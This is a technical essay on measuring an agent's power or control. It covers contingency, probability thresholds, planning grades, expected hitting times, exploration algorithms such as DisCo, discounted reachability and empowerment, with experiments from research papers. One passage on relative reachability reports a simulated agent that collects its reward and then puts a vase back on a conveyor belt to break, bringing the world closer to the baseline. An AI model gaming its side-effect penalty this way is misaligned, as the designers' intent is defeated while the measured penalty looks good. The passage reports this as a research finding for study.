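A person whose ballot the officials throw away cannot decide the result but still gets their way half the time. Barry calls that half luck. The remaining *d*/2 of a voter's chance of success is decisiveness, if a coin toss would break any tie that the voter's absence leaves.

If votes are fair coin flips, a voter's influence, *d*, is twice their success rate minus 1. Real preferences rarely behave like fair coins. Suppose three members of a five-person committee always vote together, so the other two never decide anything. If one of these two agrees with the bloc on 90% of questions and the other on 30%, their success rates are 90% and 30%, but both have zero influence. Determining whether an agent has influence therefore requires knowing how often it would have succeeded without trying.

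### Contingency as a separate condition

Control therefore requires contingency as well as reliability. Contingency explains the difference between the golfer and the gambler, who both succeed half the time. If the golfer struck the ball in a random direction, it would almost never go in, so nearly all of her success depends on how she plays. The gambler's success doesn't depend on what he calls, because he would be right half the time either way.

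Contingency alone does not show how reliably an agent can bring about an outcome. Suppose one medicine raises a patient's chance of recovery from 0 to 50%, and another, for a different illness, raises it from 50% to 100%. The contingency is 0.5 in both cases, but only the second medicine lets a doctor guarantee recovery. A full description of control over an outcome needs two numbers, such as its highest and lowest probabilities under the policies open to the agent. If these are 1 and 0, the agent can either ensure or prevent the outcome, whereas if both are 1, the outcome happens whatever the agent does.

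The value of contingency also depends on which alternative an action is compared with. In Kenny's example, drawing a card rather than leaving the pack alone raises the probability of getting a red one from 0 to 0.5, but drawing one card rather than another doesn't change the probability. The person has some influence over whether they end up holding a red card, but none over the colour of the card they draw.

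### Whether people notice the difference

Even infants respond to whether an effect depends on their own actions. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, review experiments from the 1970s in which Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile over the crib. Babies as young as three months learned to move the mobile by kicking. In similar work by John Watson, infants smiled and cooed when their movements consistently produced an effect, but not when the effect occurred regardless of what they did. A 2023 study found that infants alternated between kicking and keeping still. Alternating makes the mobile move less than constant kicking would, but it is what a person would do to compare the probability of an outcome with and without an action.

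Yiu and colleagues then tested 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults with three imaginary star-making machines. A narrator dropped stars into slots of three sizes, and each machine turned them into new stars.

- One machine always made stars of the same size, whichever slot the narrator used.
- A second made a big star from the big slot, a medium star from the medium slot and a small star from the small slot.
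- A third made stars of all three sizes at random, regardless of the slot.

Participants saw nine stars from each machine, and the stars stayed on the screen. Each machine then gained an extra-small slot, and participants had to make an extra-small star. The correct choice was the new slot on the second machine, which 81% of adults and 46% of children picked. Guessing among the three new slots would be right a third of the time. Only 5% of adults and 20% of children used the random machine.

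Participants also chose which machine they would keep for work, to make new things. Among adults, 75% chose the second machine and 7% chose the random one. Among children, 49% chose the second and 20% the random one. Someone who only counted possible sizes would rate the second and third machines equally, because each can make three sizes of star.

The remaining choices suggest that adults also care about reliability for its own sake. Yiu and colleagues call the one-size machine "purely controllable", but the choice of slot makes no difference on either that machine or the random one, so contingency on the slot is zero for both. Yet 22 adults chose the one-size machine for work and only 8 chose the random one. Among children the split was 25 to 16, which is too close to show a preference.

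When asked which machine to keep for play, both age groups shifted towards the random one, and the children's choices were split about evenly among all three. Yiu and colleagues suggest that children may be especially drawn to new information, though their answers may just be noisier than adults'. Either way, the preference for control was stronger when people had something to make.

A second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, used two machines that each let the user control one feature of a star while another varied at random. The slot determined the star's size on the first machine and its brightness on the second. Both machines could make nine kinds of star, from three sizes and three levels of brightness. After trying the machines with 18 stars, 80% of adults and 73% of children chose the first to make things bigger, and 88% of adults and 71% of children chose the second to make things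 brighter.

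## Counting only outcomes above a probability threshold

The simplest way to build reliability into a count is to set a minimum probability. The threshold count at level θ is the number of outcomes whose attainment probability is at least θ:

N(θ) = the number of outcomes *o* with V(*o*) ≥ θ.

At a level of 0.9, for example, the bull's-eye counts for a darts player only if they can hit it at least 90% of the time. Raising the level can remove outcomes from the count but never adds any. The table gives the count for the four cases, with *p* = 0.01 in the long-shot case.

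| Case | Any probability above 0 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.90 | θ = 0.95 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-switch | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Lottery | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy selector | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-shot | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The lottery scores zero when θ is above 0.001, and the long shot no longer counts when θ is above *p*. The threshold count therefore corrects the worst errors of the outcome count, but it requires choosing θ.

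### Grades that need no chosen level

Researchers in automated planning classify plans by how reliably they reach a goal, without setting a probability threshold. *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) covers problems in which one action can have several effects. A weak plan has some chance of reaching the goal, and a strong plan is certain to reach it. A strong cyclic plan works by trial and error. Success remains possible at every point, and the plan stops only when it has reached the goal. The outcome count is the number of outcomes for which an agent has a weak plan.

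Nebel and Mattmüller (2014) point out in *AI Planning* that hitting a coconut may have no effect, so no fixed number of blows is certain to break it. The agent therefore has no strong plan, but it has a strong cyclic plan, which is to keep hitting until the coconut breaks. If each blow has an independent 1/2 chance of working, the coconut is still whole after *n* blows with probability 1/2ⁿ. This approaches zero as *n* grows, so with unlimited blows the coconut breaks with probability 1, although an endless run of failures remains possible.

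The trial-and-error plan assumes that each possible effect of an action has a probability above zero every time the action is taken, which planning researchers call a fairness assumption. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019) notes that, under this assumption, strong cyclic plans are the ones that reach the goal with probability 1. Someone who keeps hitting a coconut that is too hard to break has wrongly assumed that breaking it is a possible effect.

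De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007), in *Concurrent Reachability Games*, add a grade for goals that an agent can reach with probability as close to 1 as it likes, but not with probability 1. In their example, a player hides behind a small hill and wants to get home, while an opponent holds a single snowball. The snowball hits only if the opponent throws it in the same round that the player runs. If the player runs with probability *p* in each round, the snowball hits with probability at most *p*, so the player gets home with probability at least 1 − *p*. Lowering *p* raises this bound towards 1, but *p* must stay above 0 because a player who never runs never gets home.

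| Grade | What the agent has | Type of plan | Time to reach the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | A policy that succeeds with probability above 0 | Weak | May be infinite |
| Limit-sure | For every level below 1, a policy that meets it | None | No limit, and no finite average in general |
| Almost-sure | A policy that succeeds with probability 1 | Strong cyclic | No limit, but a finite average |
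| Sure | A policy that succeeds on every run | Strong | At most the number of states |

De Alfaro and colleagues note that limit-sure and almost-sure are the same in a Markov decision process, where a single agent sees the full state. They can differ when the agent cannot see the full state. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, describe an agent that must wait for a hidden change and then commit. For example, suppose the glue in a repaired chair sets with probability one half in each minute, nobody can see whether it has set, and sitting down too early ruins the joint. Waiting *n* minutes succeeds with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so waiting longer always improves the chance of success, but no policy reaches probability 1. The modeller has to decide whether a threshold count at θ = 1 includes the repaired chair.

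A deadline removes most of these distinctions. After ten blows, the coconut is broken with probability 1 − 1/1,024, or about 0.999, so this outcome is neither sure nor almost-sure. In *What Agents Can Probably Enforce*, Bulling and Jamroga prove that "with probability 1" and "guaranteed" mean the same thing when a model has no cycles and every response by the other agents has a nonzero probability. A fixed number of steps has the same effect, because there are only finitely many possible runs and each has a nonzero probability. For outcomes with a deadline, the threshold count at θ = 1 is therefore the number of outcomes for which the agent has a strong plan.

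The grades are too coarse to measure power on their own. De Alfaro and colleagues show that they depend only on whether each transition probability is 0, 1 or something in between. A coconut that breaks once in a billion blows therefore gets the same grade as one that breaks half the time, and a selector that works 90% of the time gets the same grade as one that works 26% of the time. A count needs a probability threshold between 0 and 1 to distinguish these cases.

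### Chosen levels in practice

Engineers who verify systems mathematically routinely set such thresholds. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) gives the example of a robot that must reach its goal within ten steps with probability at least 0.8. The paper distinguishes verification, which checks whether *every* policy meets this requirement, from synthesis, which looks for *one* policy that does. Like synthesis, the threshold count requires only one such policy. If every policy meets the requirement, the robot will probably reach its goal whatever it chooses, like the pedestrian at the dead crossing with the timer.

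One task can involve several probability thresholds. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) requires an agent to reach each of a series of goals with probability at least 0.8 and, on the way to each goal, to avoid a moving obstacle with probability at least 0.7.

Bulling and Jamroga add probability thresholds to a logic of what agents can enforce. In the standard logic, a group can enforce a result only if it has a strategy that works against the worst possible response from everyone else. They consider this appropriate for life-critical systems and space missions, but too strict where a reasonable likelihood of success is enough. In their version, the group needs only a strategy that achieves the result with probability at least *p*, given a prediction of how the others will behave.

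In their example, two agents each choose between two actions, and the result depends on whether their choices match. Under the standard logic, the first agent can enforce neither result, because the second might make the choice that prevents it. But if the second agent is known to choose one particular action with probability 0.7, the first can get either result with that probability by matching the action or avoiding it, so its threshold count at θ = 0.7 is 2. This count depends on the prediction of the second agent's choice, and would fall to zero if the second agent found out what the first was about to do.

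### Keeping a way back

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) apply a threshold to a single outcome, the agent's return to its starting state. Many learning algorithms explore as if every mistake were reversible, but some mistakes, such as crashing a helicopter, are permanent. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore allow only δ-safe exploration policies, under which an agent recalled at a random time can return with probability at least δ. They reject δ = 1 as too strict for most environments, because there is nearly always a tiny chance that a sequence of events will break the system.

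They also require one return policy that works given what the agent knows. Suppose an area has two equally likely maps, and the way back is the upper path on one and the lower path on the other. A way back exists on both maps, but an agent that doesn't know which map is right may choose the wrong path. Moldovan and Abbeel regard entering this area as unsafe because the agent could find the way back only by guessing.

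They tested the method on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of Martian terrain for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend steep slopes but climb only gentle ones, so it could get trapped in a crater. They scored each run by how much it reduced uncertainty about the height of the ground.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
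| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

With no return requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least. It learned more than four times as much at the lowest of the three levels as at the highest. At δ = 1, safe exploration was impossible. A return requirement clearly helped in this simulation, but the results do not show which level is correct. That depends on how much the user would give up to avoid losing the rover, and Moldovan and Abbeel leave the choice to the user.

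Requiring that an agent always be able to return to its starting state also protects only that one outcome. Krakovna and colleagues observe that an agent under this requirement could never make an omelette, because it cannot unbreak the eggs. Lowering δ would not help, since the probability of getting the eggs back is zero.

### Sudden jumps in the count

The noisy selector has a threshold count of 4 at level 0.90 and 0 at level 0.95, though the agent is the same. Taking the logarithm makes the jump look even worse, because the log count is 2 bits at the first level and undefined at the second.

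The agent still has some control when its count is zero. If it chooses outcome A, outcome D occurs only one time in thirty. The agent can therefore avoid any given outcome with probability 0.967, which is above the 0.95 level, although it cannot secure any outcome at that level.

Small differences between plans can cause the same jump. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* includes a plan for building a sand castle that leaves the order of some steps open. The plan succeeds with probability 0.656 in the worst order and 0.672 in the best. If the agent had no other plans, a threshold of 0.66 would count the castle as under its control only if it knew the better order.

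Information can move an outcome across the threshold too. In *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gather* (2013), a planner can paint, inspect, ship or reject an item that may be flawed. Its plan must succeed with a probability of at least 0.8, but no plan does better than 0.7 without inspecting the item and acting on the result. The ability to inspect seems like it should increase the agent's power, but the threshold count rises only if the threshold is set above 0.7.

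Measurement error makes the jumps more troublesome. Suppose a tester estimates the noisy selector's success rate by trying for each outcome 100 times. If the true rate is 90%, each outcome has about a 42% chance of getting fewer than 90 successes. At θ = 0.90, the correct count is 4, but the tester would count all four outcomes in only about 12% of tests.

The threshold count also depends on how finely the modeller describes the outcomes. Merging outcomes can never raise the outcome count, but it can raise the threshold count. A darts player who cannot reliably hit any particular square millimetre has a threshold count of zero if each square millimetre is an outcome. If the outcomes are the left and right halves of the board, the same player may have a count of two.

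### Why reachability above a threshold does not chain

If an agent can possibly get from A to B and from B to C, it can possibly get from A to C. The same holds for getting there with probability 1, but not for probability thresholds between 0 and 1.

Suppose a robot can get from the hall to the kitchen with probability 0.9, and from the kitchen to the cellar with probability 0.9. There is no other route, and a failed attempt leaves the robot stuck, so it reaches the cellar from the hall with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the threshold is 0.9, the kitchen counts as reachable from the hall and the cellar counts as reachable from the kitchen, but the cellar does not count as reachable from the hall. The probability of completing seven such steps is 0.48. For a ten-step route to meet the threshold, each step must succeed about 99% of the time.

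A modeller therefore cannot map all the steps that meet the threshold and count the places they connect. The map would include the cellar, and in a large building it could include rooms that the robot almost never reaches. Moldovan and Abbeel found a similar problem with labelling individual actions as safe. In one of their examples, two policies begin with the same action in the same state. One has a 0.8 probability of return, while the other then repeats a risky action and is certain to end in a trap.

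The remedy is to calculate each probability over the whole route from the starting point. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* does this by requiring a probability of 0.8 for each goal from the start. With three goals in sequence and equally difficult legs, each leg would have to succeed about 93% of the time.

Failures reduce the probability of success much less when the agent can recover from them. If the robot gets a second attempt at each doorway, each step succeeds with probability 0.99 and the whole trip with probability 0.98. The threshold count reflects this benefit as long as the model includes the retries and the time they take.

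### Why one half is a natural minimum

When the threshold θ is one half or less, the count can still include outcomes that an agent reaches only by luck. A single coin toss gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each, so at θ = 0.5 both count as outcomes the agent controls. The crossing with the sensor also has a count of 2 at this threshold, although the pedestrian has no influence there. In Bulling and Jamroga's example, the first agent would also have a count of 2 without any influence if the second chose each action half the time, because both results would have a probability of 0.5 whatever the first agent did.

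The probabilities of exclusive outcomes under one policy add up to 1, so a single policy can give at most 1/θ of them a probability of θ or more. At θ = 0.001, up to 1,000 outcomes can reach the threshold under one policy, as in the lottery. When θ is above one half, only one can, so an agent with a threshold count of 4 must have at least four policies, each making a different outcome more likely than not.

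Levels above one half therefore also ensure some contingency when the count is 2 or more. Suppose one policy gives outcome A a probability of at least θ and another does the same for outcome B. Under the second policy, A has a probability of at most 1 − θ. Switching to the first policy raises the probability of A by at least

θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1.

At θ = 0.9 this difference is at least 0.8, but at θ = 0.51 it may be only 0.02. An agent choosing between a coin that lands heads 51% of the time and one that lands tails 51% of the time has a count of 2 at θ = 0.51. A threshold barely above one half rules out pure luck but requires little control.

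If the count is 1, the agent may have no influence, as at the dead crossing with the timer. The log count is then 0 bits, which is correct.

### Choosing a level or reporting them all

The best reasons for choosing a particular threshold come from how the result will be used. In safety engineering, technical standards set the threshold. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes safety integrity levels, which specify acceptable probabilities or rates of failure and underlie standards for safety-critical systems. For example, engineers have used such standards to compare two airbag system designs.

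The payoffs for success and failure can also determine the threshold. If a courier earns £10 for a parcel that arrives on time and pays £90 for one that is late, accepting the job breaks even at a success probability of 0.9. If the penalty were £10, it would break even at 0.5. But a count over many outcomes with different stakes would need a different threshold for each one, and a general measure of power usually doesn't include information about the stakes.

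Asadi and colleagues also caution that simplifications and imprecision in a model make the right threshold hard to choose. They see this as a reason to ask whether an agent can get arbitrarily close to certainty. That standard is usually too strict for measuring power because, like Brown's requirement of success in every world, it gives the noisy selector no credit.

Alternatively, one can report the count N(θ) at every threshold θ. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that analysts often compute the best achievable probability instead of only checking it against a threshold. Once these probabilities are known for all outcomes, one can draw the whole curve of N(θ) with no extra work. The noisy selector's curve stays at 4 up to θ = 0.9 and then drops to 0. A reader who sees the whole curve is less likely to mistake this drop for a fact about the agent.

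The full curve describes one agent well, but comparing two agents' curves does not always show which is more powerful. The four switches are easy to compare with the noisy selector because they do at least as well at every level. Two perfectly reliable switches have a count of 2 at every level, which is lower than the selector's count at levels up to 0.9 and higher at levels above 0.9. Ranking these two agents requires deciding how much reliability matters. Averaging each curve would produce a single number, but it would treat every level as equally important.

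Even the lottery's curve is above that of the four switches at levels up to 0.001, so the curves can rank the switches higher only if they leave out the lowest levels. Starting the curves just above one half does this, and the reason for that cutoff doesn't depend on the stakes, because each counted outcome then needs its own policy. But the cutoff also excludes all outcomes that stay unlikely whatever the agent does, including those it can make much more likely by trying.

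## Expected time to reach an outcome

An agent that can keep trying may be certain to reach an outcome eventually and still have little practical control over it. If each blow has a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking a coconut, an agent with no deadline will eventually break it, so this outcome passes every probability threshold. Measuring how long the agent takes distinguishes this coconut from one that breaks at the second blow.

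The expected hitting time of a state is the average number of steps before the agent first arrives there. Since power depends on what the agent could do, the usual choice is the policy with the lowest average:

T(*s*) = the minimum, over all policies π, of E[steps to first reach *s* | π].

A run that never reaches the outcome takes infinitely many steps, so if every policy leaves some chance of such a run, the expected hitting time is infinite.

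In *Autonomous Exploration For Navigating In MDPs*, Lim and Auer (2012) defined a learning problem based on expected hitting time. An agent with no reward must learn to navigate an unknown and possibly infinite world. To keep the task finite, the agent only has to learn to reach states that take at most L steps on average from its starting point. Tarbouriech and colleagues call these states L-controllable. The number of L-controllable states could measure an agent's power, with L replacing the threshold θ.

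### Why a nearer state can be harder to control

In the example from Tarbouriech and colleagues, the agent controls a final state but none of the nearer states on the way to it. Suppose the first step leads to one of *k* equally likely intermediate states, and one more step leads from any of them to the final state. The expected hitting time of the final state is then exactly 2 steps.

Now suppose the agent wants one particular intermediate state. Its first step succeeds with probability 1/*k*. After a miss, it can use a reset action, which takes one step and returns it to the start. It needs *k* attempts on average, and every attempt except the last requires a reset, so the expected hitting time is

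*k* + (*k* − 1) = 2*k* − 1.

With ten intermediate states, this is 19 steps, compared with 2 for the final state. At L = 3, the limit in the original example, the final state is controllable, but the intermediate states are not if there are three or more of them.

By the same reasoning, if a one-step attempt succeeds with probability *q* and the reset is available, the agent needs 1/*q* attempts on average, or 2/*q* − 1 steps including resets. The table shows the results for the four cases, with *p* = 0.01 for the long shot.

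| Case | Average steps with only one attempt | Average steps with a one-step reset | Count at L = 2 | Count at L = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-switch | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Lottery | Infinite | 1,999 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Noisy selector | Infinite | 1.22 | 4 | 4 |
| Long-shot | 1, 1 and infinite | 1, 1 and 199 | 2 | 3 |

In these cases, limiting the average time is the same as setting a probability threshold. The average 2/*q* − 1 is at most L exactly when *q* is at least 2/(L + 1), so L = 3 corresponds to θ = 0.5. The count therefore jumps as L changes, just as the threshold count does when θ changes.

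The lottery scores 1,000 at L = 2,000 because an agent that can redraw until it gets the result it wants does choose the result, although it needs about 2,000 steps. If the agent has to keep its first draw, its score is zero at every L. The outcome count is 1,000 in both cases, so it overstates the agent's control when the agent can't redraw.

### What the average leaves out

Two routes with the same expected hitting time can differ a lot in reliability. Suppose one route always takes 10 steps, while another takes 1 step with probability 0.9 and 91 steps otherwise, so both average 10 steps. An agent with a deadline of 20 steps should take the first route, and an agent with a deadline of 5 steps should take the second.

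The expected hitting time limits the probability of missing a deadline. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds *c* times its average with probability at most 1/*c*. An agent with an expected hitting time of 10 steps therefore arrives within 100 steps with probability at least 0.9. Likewise, every L-controllable state meets a probability threshold of 0.9 when the deadline is 10L steps.

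An agent can have a short hitting time for an outcome without having any choice about reaching it. If each leg of the train journey with twelve stations takes one step, all twelve stations are L-controllable at L = 12, even though the passenger cannot avoid any of them. "Controllable" here means that the agent gets there dependably, so contingency needs a separate check.

### Incrementally controllable states

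An agent in an unfamiliar world has to discover which states it can control. Lim and Auer showed that finding every L-controllable state can take a number of steps that grows exponentially with L. The difficulty comes from states like the final one in the example above. To get there, the agent must pass through states that it cannot reach reliably, so it cannot easily return to them to explore further.

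They therefore restricted the task to incrementally controllable states, which an agent can reach within L steps on average by travelling only through other incrementally controllable states. If it lands anywhere else on the way, it must reset. Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2023), in *Layered State Discovery for Incremental Autonomous Exploration*, give an equivalent definition that builds the set in layers:

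1. Start with a set that contains only the starting state.
2. Find every state that the agent can reach within L steps on average, using a policy that resets whenever it is outside the current set.
3. Replace the current set with the states found, and repeat until nothing new appears.

For example, suppose a corridor has a line of rooms, each one step from the next, and L = 3. The first three passes add the first three rooms in order, one per pass. No later pass adds the fourth room, because the limit applies to the whole distance from the start.

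In the example with ten intermediate states and L = 3, only the starting state is incrementally controllable. Counting only incrementally controllable states is too strict a measure of power for an agent that already knows its surroundings, because that agent can reach the final state in two steps every time, whether or not a newcomer could efficiently discover how. The count is better suited to estimating how much control an agent could acquire by exploring.

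### The DisCo algorithm

Tarbouriech and colleagues designed an algorithm called DisCo, short for "Discover and Control", that finds these states and learns a good policy for reaching each one. It keeps a set of states that it can already control and a list of candidates that it has seen but cannot yet control. It works as follows:

1. **Collect samples.** The agent travels to each controlled state and tries every action there many times. This improves its estimates of the transition probabilities, and any new state it lands in becomes a candidate.
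2. **Filter the candidates.** The algorithm sets aside a candidate if no action in any controlled state leads there with an estimated probability of at least about 1/L. If the chance is below 1/L at every step, the agent needs more than L steps on average.
3. **Plan.** For each remaining candidate, the algorithm computes the shortest average route through controlled states. It makes optimistic assumptions where its estimates are still uncertain.
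4. **Add a state or stop.** If the shortest of these routes takes at most L steps, its destination joins the controlled set, and the algorithm returns to the first step. Otherwise, or if the filter leaves no candidates, exploration ends.
5. **Recompute the policies.** States added late may provide shortcuts to states added early, so the algorithm plans every route again using the final set.

With high probability, DisCo finds every incrementally L-controllable state. Its policy for each one takes at most ε steps more, on average, than the best policy that stays within the incrementally controllable set. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of exploration steps is at most

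L⁵ΓSA/ε² + L³S²A/ε.

Here A is the number of actions, S is the number of states that are incrementally controllable within L + ε steps, and Γ is the largest number of those states that a single action can lead to. The first term dominates when ε is small, so halving ε multiplies the bound by four, and doubling L multiplies it by 32 even if S stays the same.

The bound grows only logarithmically with the total number of states in the world, so the time needed to find out what an agent can control depends mainly on how much it can control.

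DisCo improved on Lim and Auer's algorithm, UcbExplore, whose bound grows with 1/ε³. UcbExplore also guarantees only that the agent reaches each state within about L steps, even if the state is two steps away. In a simulated chain of states with L = 4.5, DisCo found the controllable states faster than UcbExplore at all three error levels tested, and the difference was largest at the smallest error.

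*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Autonomous Exploration and Multi-Goal Stochastic Shortest Path* (Cai, Ma and Du, 2022) expresses the error as a fraction of L, which turns the L⁵ in DisCo's bound into L³. The paper's algorithm, VALAE, reduces this to L. The paper also proves that every algorithm for this problem needs at least about LSA/ε² steps in the worst case, so the dependence on L and ε can be improved only slightly further.

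Chen and colleagues point out that VALAE's bound depends on the number of states within 2L steps, which can be exponentially larger than the number within L. The bound for their algorithm, LAE, avoids this dependence and is still linear in L. LAE also works when the world has infinitely many states. It allows an error proportional to each state's distance, so the policy for a nearby state must be more precise than the policy for a distant one.

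In *Autonomous Exploration for Navigating in MDPs Using Blackbox RL Algorithms*, Gajane, Auer and Ortner showed how to convert any learning algorithm into an explorer if its average loss per step, compared with the best policy, shrinks towards zero. This approach is more general, but its bound grows faster with the numbers of states and actions.

All these algorithms require a reset action that works in every state. This is reasonable for a computer game or a simulated robot, but a real robot that falls into a crater cannot reset itself to the start. Without a reset, the expected hitting time can be infinite, because the agent may get stuck and never reach the outcome.

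### When the average is infinite

If an agent succeeds with probability 0.999999 and never gets another attempt, its expected time to reach the outcome is infinite, the same as for an impossible outcome. Expected time therefore errs in the opposite direction from counting possible outcomes. Suppose each of the four switches has a one-in-a-billion chance of a fault that permanently prevents its outcome. All four outcomes are still possible, but the number with a finite expected time falls from four to zero.

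The average can also be infinite when success is certain. Suppose a counter stands on an endless line of squares and moves one square left or right at each step, depending on the toss of a fair coin. The target is the next square to the right. Let *r* be the probability that the counter ever gets there. Half the time it arrives at once. Otherwise it is two squares away and has to make up each of them in turn, so

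*r* = ½ + ½*r*².

The only solution is *r* = 1, which means that the counter is certain to arrive. Now let *h* be the expected number of steps. The first step always takes one, and half the time the counter then has two squares to make up, so

*h* = 1 + ½ × 2*h* = 1 + *h*.

No finite number satisfies this equation, so the expected time is infinite. Most runs are still short. Half of all runs succeed at the first step, about 92% within 100 steps, and about 99.2% within 10,000. The few remaining runs are long enough to make the average infinite.

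This can happen only with infinitely many states. If a wall stands *m* squares to the left of the start and always turns the counter back, the expected time is 2*m* + 1 steps. That is 2,001 steps for a wall 1,000 squares away and about two million for a wall a million squares away. The counter's chance of arriving within 100 steps is the same in both cases. An expected time can therefore depend heavily on a distant part of the world that most runs never visit.

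Permanent traps cause the same problem in a finite world. Suppose each attempt takes one step and has a 1% chance of success and a 1% chance of trapping the agent forever. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent tries again. Success and the trap are equally likely to come first, so the agent eventually succeeds with probability 0.01/(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.5. Its expected hitting time is infinite because half of all runs never reach the outcome.

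Averaging over only the successful runs gives a finite but misleading number. Each step has a 2% chance of ending the run, either in success or in the trap, so the successful runs take 50 steps on average. Without the trap, the agent would always succeed and would take 100 steps on average. Adding the trap makes the agent appear twice as fast because it ends many of the runs that would have succeeded late.

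### Remedies for dead ends

One remedy is a reset that works even inside the trap. If the reset takes one step, the expected time in this example becomes 101 steps. The policies of Gajane and colleagues cap each attempt at (1 + 1/ε)L steps and then reset, even if the agent does not know that it is stuck. For L = 10 and ε = 0.1, the cap is 110 steps. Measures that assume a reset are accurate only for agents that have one.

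Another option is to add a fixed number of steps, D, to each attempt that ends in the trap. Attempts end after 50 steps on average and half of them end in the trap, so the average becomes 50 + D/2. This is 100 steps with D = 100 and 550 with D = 1,000. A safe route that takes 300 steps is worse in the first case and better in the second. The comparison therefore depends on D, which the definition of hitting time doesn't specify.

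A modeller can instead choose the policies with the highest probability of ever reaching the outcome, and then the fastest among them. This method needs no penalty for the trap, but it puts any gain in probability, however small, ahead of any saving in time. An agent following this rule would accept a million extra steps to raise its chance of success from 0.999998 to 0.999999.

Setting a deadline also avoids infinite values. In the trap example, the agent succeeds within 100 steps with probability 0.43, compared with 0.63 if there is no trap. These are attainment probabilities for the outcome "arrived by step 100", so setting a deadline replaces expected time with attainment probability, the measure that the threshold count uses.

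### Discounted reachability

Discounting gives a single number that is always finite and depends on both probability and time. An agent that arrives after *n* steps scores γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, and an agent that never arrives scores 0. Discounted reachability is the best average score that any policy achieves:

R(*s*) = the maximum, over all policies π, of E[γᴺ | π],

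where *N* is the number of steps needed to reach *s*. At γ = 0.99, a state that the agent is certain to reach in 10 steps scores 0.904, and one that it is certain to reach in 69 steps scores about 0.5. As γ approaches 1, Krakovna and colleagues prove, the score approaches the highest probability of ever arriving.

A score between 0 and 1 does not reveal whether an outcome is slow or unlikely. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of success at each step and can try forever. If it fails, it is back where it began but one step later, so

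R = 0.99 × (0.01 + 0.99R), which gives R = 0.0099/0.0199 ≈ 0.497.

An agent that gets a single coin toss and succeeds only on heads scores 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. This is almost equal to the first agent's score, even though the first agent is certain to succeed eventually and the second fails half the time. Changing the discount factor makes the difference between their scores larger.

| Discount factor | 1% chance per step, retried forever | One coin toss | 1% chance of success and 1% chance of a trap per step |
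|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.083 | 0.450 | 0.076 |
| 0.99 | 0.497 | 0.495 | 0.332 |
| 0.999 | 0.909 | 0.4995 | 0.476 |
| Limit as γ approaches 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Discounting at γ = 0.99 trades off delay and risk exactly right if the world has a 1% chance of ending before each step is complete, because the score is then the agent's true probability of arriving in time. The two agents would then have nearly the same chance of success. Without such a hazard, γ merely sets an exchange rate between delay and risk, and a wait of 69 steps lowers the score as much as a 50% chance of failure. Reporting scores at several discount factors shows how much the result depends on that rate.

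### Relative reachability as a penalty for side effects

Krakovna and colleagues use discounted reachability in their relative reachability penalty. The penalty compares the current state with a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. It equals

the average over all states *s* of max(R(*s* from the baseline) − R(*s* from the current state), 0).

Suppose a room has two vases and the agent breaks the first. Of the four possible combinations, the agent can no longer reach "both intact", which would have scored 1, or "only the second broken", which would have scored γ. The penalty is (1 + γ)/4, or 0.4975 at γ = 0.99. Being one step closer to "both broken" does not reduce the penalty, because the measure counts only losses.

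Without discounting, the penalty applies only to changes that reduce the chance of ever reaching some state. Discounting extends the penalty to changes that the agent can undo but that make some states slower to reach. If a state goes from one step away to eleven steps away, its score falls from 0.990 to 0.895.

Discounting changed the agent's behaviour in one simulated grid world, where it earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase reached the end and broke. When the baseline was the world as it would be if the agent had never acted, the vase was broken in the baseline but intact after the agent removed it. With discounting, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to bring the world closer to the baseline. Without discounting, it left the vase off the belt, because removing it was reversible and so carried no penalty.

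Using the starting state as the baseline caused another problem. In a grid world with a sushi restaurant, the agent took a dish off the belt before a customer could eat it. Eating the dish is irreversible, so it would have made other states less reachable than they were at the start and raised the agent's penalty. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action, including its delayed effects, with doing nothing for just that step. They note that this baseline fails when doing nothing is disastrous. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

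The program that estimated reachability in these experiments assumed that every action has a predictable effect. Under this assumption, discounted reachability depends only on the length of the shortest route. The results therefore support relative reachability as a way to penalise lost options and delay, but the experiments did not test how well it balances delay against risk.

### Empowerment as time saved

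Expected hitting time can also account for contingency if it is used to measure how much time the agent saves by choosing its behaviour. In October 2026, Ji and colleagues proved that a version of empowerment measures exactly this. Their agent has a set of skills, each a policy that it selects at the start and follows until the attempt ends at a random time. It then begins again from the same starting state. They compare the average number of attempts until one ends in a given target state when the agent picks a new skill at random each time and when it commits to one skill.

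If an attempt ends in the target with probability *P*, the agent needs 1/*P* attempts on average. Committing to a skill therefore reduces the logarithm of the expected number of attempts by

log(1/*P*(target)) − log(1/*P*(target | skill)) = log[*P*(target | skill)/*P*(target)].

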